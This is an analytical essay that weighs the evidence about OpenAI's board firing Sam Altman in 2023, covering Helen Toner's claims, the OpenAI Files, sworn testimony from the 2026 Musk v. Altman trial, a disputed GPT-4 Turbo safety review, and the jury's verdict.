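Toner was probably wrong to say that Altman had been fired from his previous job as head of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. The Washington Post had cited three anonymous sources who said the firm had asked him to leave. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, replied that it had told Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and would have been happy with either choice. Toner had no first-hand knowledge of his departure, so this is a reason to discount what she repeated from the press, but a much smaller reason to doubt what she said about meetings she attended.

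She also explained why the directors had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns, one of the failings the WilmerHale review identified. They believed he would do everything he could to undermine them if he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. That may justify surprising him, but it does not explain why they had no fuller account ready for the staff once he knew.

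To explain the staff's revolt, Toner said employees had heard that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned with a new board of his choosing. She added that some feared retaliation and others stood to make a lot of money from a coming tender offer. These motives are plausible, and they weaken the employees' letter as evidence for Altman. Only the fear of retaliation is evidence against him, because employees would have wanted to save their company and their equity whether or not he had misled the board.

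### The exchange in the Economist

The weekend before the interview came out, Toner and McCauley had published an article in the Economist. They argued that OpenAI could not regulate itself and that governments should step in, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024). They also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to support the WilmerHale review's conclusion and had not shown the report to employees, the press or the public. The old board was poorly placed to complain about this, since it had given even fewer specifics when it fired Altman.

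Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review. The producers of The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript and invited him to comment, but Taylor replied instead. In a statement that the podcast read out in full, he said he was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues" and repeated the review's finding that worries about safety, speed or money had not led to the firing. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

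Taylor's statement is a good answer to the theory that the directors fired Altman because they thought OpenAI's technology was dangerous. It does not address Toner's earlier claim that Altman misled the board, and Taylor did not deny any of her four examples. His silence is weak evidence, since a chairman may have legal and commercial reasons to avoid arguing over details in public. Taylor and Summers did write that they had found Altman highly forthcoming, but they were describing the months after his return.

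Toner's allegation about safety processes is compatible with the review if the directors objected to being misinformed and had not concluded that the products were unsafe. Still, if false safety information was one of their main reasons, its absence from OpenAI's published summary is a little surprising. Perhaps the issue mattered less in November 2023 than Toner's later account suggests, or perhaps the new board preferred to leave it out.

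### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a website they called the most comprehensive collection to date of "publicly documented concerns" about the company. It covers OpenAI's restructuring, transparency and safety, conflicts of interest, and Altman's integrity. The two groups said they had received no funding or help from Musk, Anthropic or any other OpenAI competitor.

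Field reports in *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* that Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had spent about a year collecting public information about OpenAI. The OpenAI Files draw on more than 200 sources, including legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports. Nolan (2025) notes in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that news outlets had already published much of the material. The publishers mainly organised it, with charts that include their best guess at OpenAI's corporate structure.

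The publishers drew strong conclusions from this material. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) quotes the group's executive director, Sacha Haworth, as saying the research showed that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and "engaged in self-dealing". The website itself mostly quotes other sources. For example, it takes the terms of the exit agreements from Vox and Leike's complaint about "shiny products" from his own post.

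The most striking quotations in the OpenAI Files first became public in May 2025, in Karen Hao's reporting for The Atlantic. Hao reported that in 2023 Murati said she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Sutskever said he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button". The quotations are good evidence that two senior executives had lost confidence in Altman before the firing, but they contain no example of him telling the directors something false.

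Repeating an allegation adds weight to it only if the person repeating it has some independent way of knowing whether it is true. An allegation about Loopt, Altman's first start-up, is an example. In December 2023 The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that senior employees there had twice urged the board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Toner repeated this on the podcast, prefacing it with "apparently". The Files include it in a claim, summarised by Filonov, that colleagues tried to remove Altman at each of the three main organisations where he worked.

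Suppose someone starts with even odds on the Loopt story and thinks the Journal was twice as likely to publish it if it was true as if it was false. The Journal's report raises the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%. Toner and the OpenAI Files would probably have repeated the Journal's story whether or not it was true, so the probability should stay at about 67%. Counting them as two more reports of equal strength would instead raise the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

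Accounts with similar wording may also come from the same source. In December 2023 The Washington Post reported that senior employees had described Altman as psychologically abusive. Toner said that two executives had used the phrase "psychological abuse" when they spoke to the board that October. They may well have been among the employees in the Post's report, in which case both accounts describe the same complaints. Hao's book attributes the same phrase to Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020. Their complaint has a separate origin, so it is additional evidence, though weaker because Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

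A collection of concerns also leaves out the people who had none. One forum user, writing about Toner's interview, guessed that a journalist could find at least five employees at almost any large company who would anonymously call the chief executive manipulative. If that is right, even a long list of such complaints is weak evidence that Altman was worse than his peers. Named, first-hand statements are more useful. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote publicly that Altman had always been nice to him but had "lied to me on various occasions". Because Irving was describing his own experience, his statement adds evidence that another quotation from Toner would not, although he did not say what the lies were.

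## The sworn testimony of 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. He asked the court to remove both men from their posts and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit $150 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Musk said he was responding to the same deceptive conduct that the board had noticed before it fired Altman, so his lawyers questioned the people behind the firing under oath. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Sutskever and Altman testified in person, and jurors watched recorded depositions of Murati, Toner and McCauley.

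The testimony is better evidence than the anonymous press reports of 2023, because the witnesses gave their names, had a reason not to lie under oath, and could be questioned by OpenAI's lawyers as well as Musk's. They could still misremember events or have a motive to mislead. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers focused on whatever most damaged Altman.

### The "consistent pattern of lying"

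On the first page of his 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In his October 2025 deposition, he confirmed that he had believed this and had thought the right response was "termination". He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

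Reuters reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence. In his deposition, he said that he collected the screenshots after the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked for them, which suggests a less methodical effort. Either way, he wanted Altman gone well before he wrote the memo, so it should count as one side's case rather than as an inquiry.

Sutskever had interests on both sides. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, which gave him a reason to protect the company. But he also ran a rival company and had his vote to fire Altman to defend, although he had publicly regretted it within days.

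Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events", and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Both women had voted for the firing and lost their seats over it, so they had reputations to defend. Their testimony is strong evidence that the directors distrusted Altman, which the WilmerHale review had already found, but weaker evidence that their distrust was justified.

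Murati was more precise. According to Khaleej Times, she said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". In his deposition, Sutskever gave the example of Altman telling him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had perceived that as lying. This is a fair question, because a manager who hates conflict may tell each person what they want to hear without planning to deceive them. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Sutskever and Murati had complained about Altman's conflict-averse style. Directors could not safely rely on what such a manager told them, but "lying" may be too strong a word for some of what the memo described.

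Altman denied the accusations in general terms. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and after a pause he said, "I think so." Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley and said they had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His denial is almost no evidence either way, because he would probably have denied the charge whether or not it was true, especially since Musk was trying to have him removed. A detailed answer about any of the incidents would have been more useful.

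Altman did acknowledge at the trial that he had an indirect stake in OpenAI through an investment by Y Combinator, although he had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, Tech Brew reported. His statement to the Senate was true only of equity he held directly. His lawyers accused Molo of presenting "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", but this one had substance. As with the Startup Fund, Altman left out a fact that his listeners would have wanted to know.

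### The safety-review episode

The most specific allegation in the testimony is about OpenAI's deployment safety board. Murati said Altman told her that the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through that board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

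Sutskever's memo has a section on the same dispute, headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer called it "the Turbo matter", so the model was evidently GPT-4 Turbo. Because the allegation was in the memo, the three independent directors had it before they fired Altman, which makes it relevant to the removal claim in a way that the scandals of 2024 are not. But the memo does not corroborate Murati, because Sutskever's information came from her. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He admitted that in hindsight he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed sending it for review.

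The accounts conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed. Murati said it was. Molo contended that Altman released it without a review and falsely told others that it did not need one, and Toner had also testified that it was released without a review. The review may have taken place only after the release, the witnesses may have been thinking of different versions of the model, or one of them may be wrong. The deployment of GPT-4 in India, which also alarmed the directors, was a separate incident and does not explain the conflict.

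If Murati is right, the safeguard worked because she did not take Altman's word. That makes the episode less dangerous but does not excuse a false statement.

It is also unclear what the lawyers had told Altman. He may have invented their approval, misunderstood Kwon, or had advice from someone else in the legal department. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon was still general counsel at the time, and Sutskever did not remember. Neither Kwon nor Altman seems to have given a public account of the conversation.

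The episode supports the candour claim more than the exit agreements do, because Murati, a senior executive, described a specific statement under oath and said she had checked it at the time. Its main limitation is that Altman made the statement to her rather than to the board. If he also told the directors that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, as Toner testified, and knew this was wrong, he misled the board about safety.

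David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that if the facts were as Molo described them, a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts that the trial never established. His view is still reasonable, because OpenAI's directors could not oversee safety if the chief executive misreported which models needed a review. But a charge this serious also gave the directors more reason to ask Kwon about it before acting.

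### How the old board built its case

Sutskever's deposition contains the best evidence both for the candour claim and against the board's procedure. He said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon or others named in the memo, including Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

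Sutskever repeated some secondhand accusations without checking them. He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and pitting people against each other. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham later disputed the charge. Sutskever also sent the directors a critical memo about Brockman. He repeated Murati's story that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, but did not check it with Brockman.

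The memo recommended that the directors talk to certain employees, including Bob McGrew, a senior research executive. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so and did not recall any discussion of it. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". But when she asked whether he had learned any facts that changed his view, he said no.

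Much of the memo came from Murati, so the memo and her testimony are not two independent accounts. Her complaints do predate the crisis. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which Murati told Altman that "constant panic" was causing chaos and that she did not want to learn of his concerns from other people. She therefore probably did not invent her grievances to help remove him. But they were mostly about disorder, and she testified that her criticism was "completely management related".

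The directors did not rely on the memo alone. Toner and McCauley had dealt with Altman themselves, and Murati had spoken to board members directly. The directors also had some reason to keep their inquiries narrow, since anyone they questioned might have warned Altman. Sutskever said he sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried it would leak, and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". That risk explains why the directors did not interview dozens of people, but not why they did not question Kwon, whose answer could have confirmed or undermined their most concrete example. They could also have put Altman on leave while outside lawyers spoke to everyone named.

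Sutskever agreed that the process "was rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He had helped to make the decision, so his criticism is more persuasive than the same criticism from Altman's allies.

Sutskever also testified that he had supported asking Toner to leave the board at least once. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish her October 2023 paper, which he remembered as praising Anthropic. Altman therefore had credible support for wanting her removed, but this doesn't answer the charge that Altman misreported McCauley's views to achieve it.

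### After the firing

The record of the following weekend is worse for the board. Sutskever testified that within a day or two of the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it and that Toner was the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

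OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a motive by asking about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. But if the directors had fired Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would presumably have worked out the practical obstacles first. The lack of any plan for what to do once Altman had gone better explains the hurried talks. This lack of planning counts against the outcome claim but has almost no bearing on whether Altman had misled anyone.

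Sutskever also identified Toner as the source of the remark that angered the staff. Executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, and putting it even more directly than that. Her reply was a disastrous way to win over frightened executives, but it is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, because the directors owed their loyalty to the mission and not to the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, though he thought the answer at that moment was "definitely" no.

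### Would OpenAI have been better off without Altman?

Murati is the most difficult witness for anyone who thinks later events vindicated the board. She considered Altman deceptive at times, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. According to Field, she was the first to sign the staff letter. Unlike most of the signatories, who knew little about the board's evidence, she had supplied much of it. She texted Altman that weekend that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you".

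In June 2026 Mira Murati said at a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report. She had little commercial reason to flatter him, because her company, Thinking Machines Lab, competes with OpenAI and lost three members of its founding team to OpenAI in January 2026 (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). But she had a reason to defend her change of sides. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports her saying that the company would have "imploded" without her involvement.

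This defence is somewhat circular. OpenAI was in danger of collapse because its staff were threatening to leave, and Murati helped lead them. Toner testified that Murati never told her team how much her complaints had contributed to the firing. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but she may be right that the firing could have held if Murati had openly supported it. If so, the directors should have secured her support before they acted.

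Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee called by Musk's lawyers, had also signed the letter. According to Sarkari Forms, she testified that she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. So by the time of the revolt, someone could share the directors' priorities and still think Altman's return was the better option. Murati's and Campbell's evidence makes it doubtful that OpenAI would have done better if the botched firing had stood, but it has much less bearing on whether a well-prepared firing would have been better.

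Altman's supporters can also point to the company's growth. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, and its nonprofit's share was worth an estimated $200 billion. Altman testified that he did not believe he could have raised that much through philanthropy. OpenAI's lawyer asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept the nonprofit from pursuing any part of the mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more if its board had done its duty.

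A better reply is that the old board's duty was to the mission, and a company can be worth a great deal while failing its mission. The growth also doesn't show that OpenAI needed Altman in particular. By the spring of 2026, investors had reportedly offered to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $800 billion, so another capable chief executive might have done well in the same boom. The money still matters, because a charity can do more with $200 billion than with a share of a company whose staff have left.

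Despite that gain, the public may have lost some independent oversight. Altman said one of his main conditions for returning was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". By 2026 he was chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company it was supposed to oversee. When Molo asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, he said he had "no present intent of doing so". The other directors could still dismiss him, but they would know that his last dismissal ended with his return and a new board.

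### The verdict

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, as the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026), so they did not have to say whom they believed.

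The verdict therefore did not decide whether Altman had lied. A victory for Musk might not have settled whether the old board was right either, because his claims were about the misuse of a charity and unjust enrichment, and Altman's treatment of his directors was only part of the evidence.

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. To succeed, Musk would have to overturn a finding about when he should have sued, and that finding has nothing to do with what Altman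 told his board.
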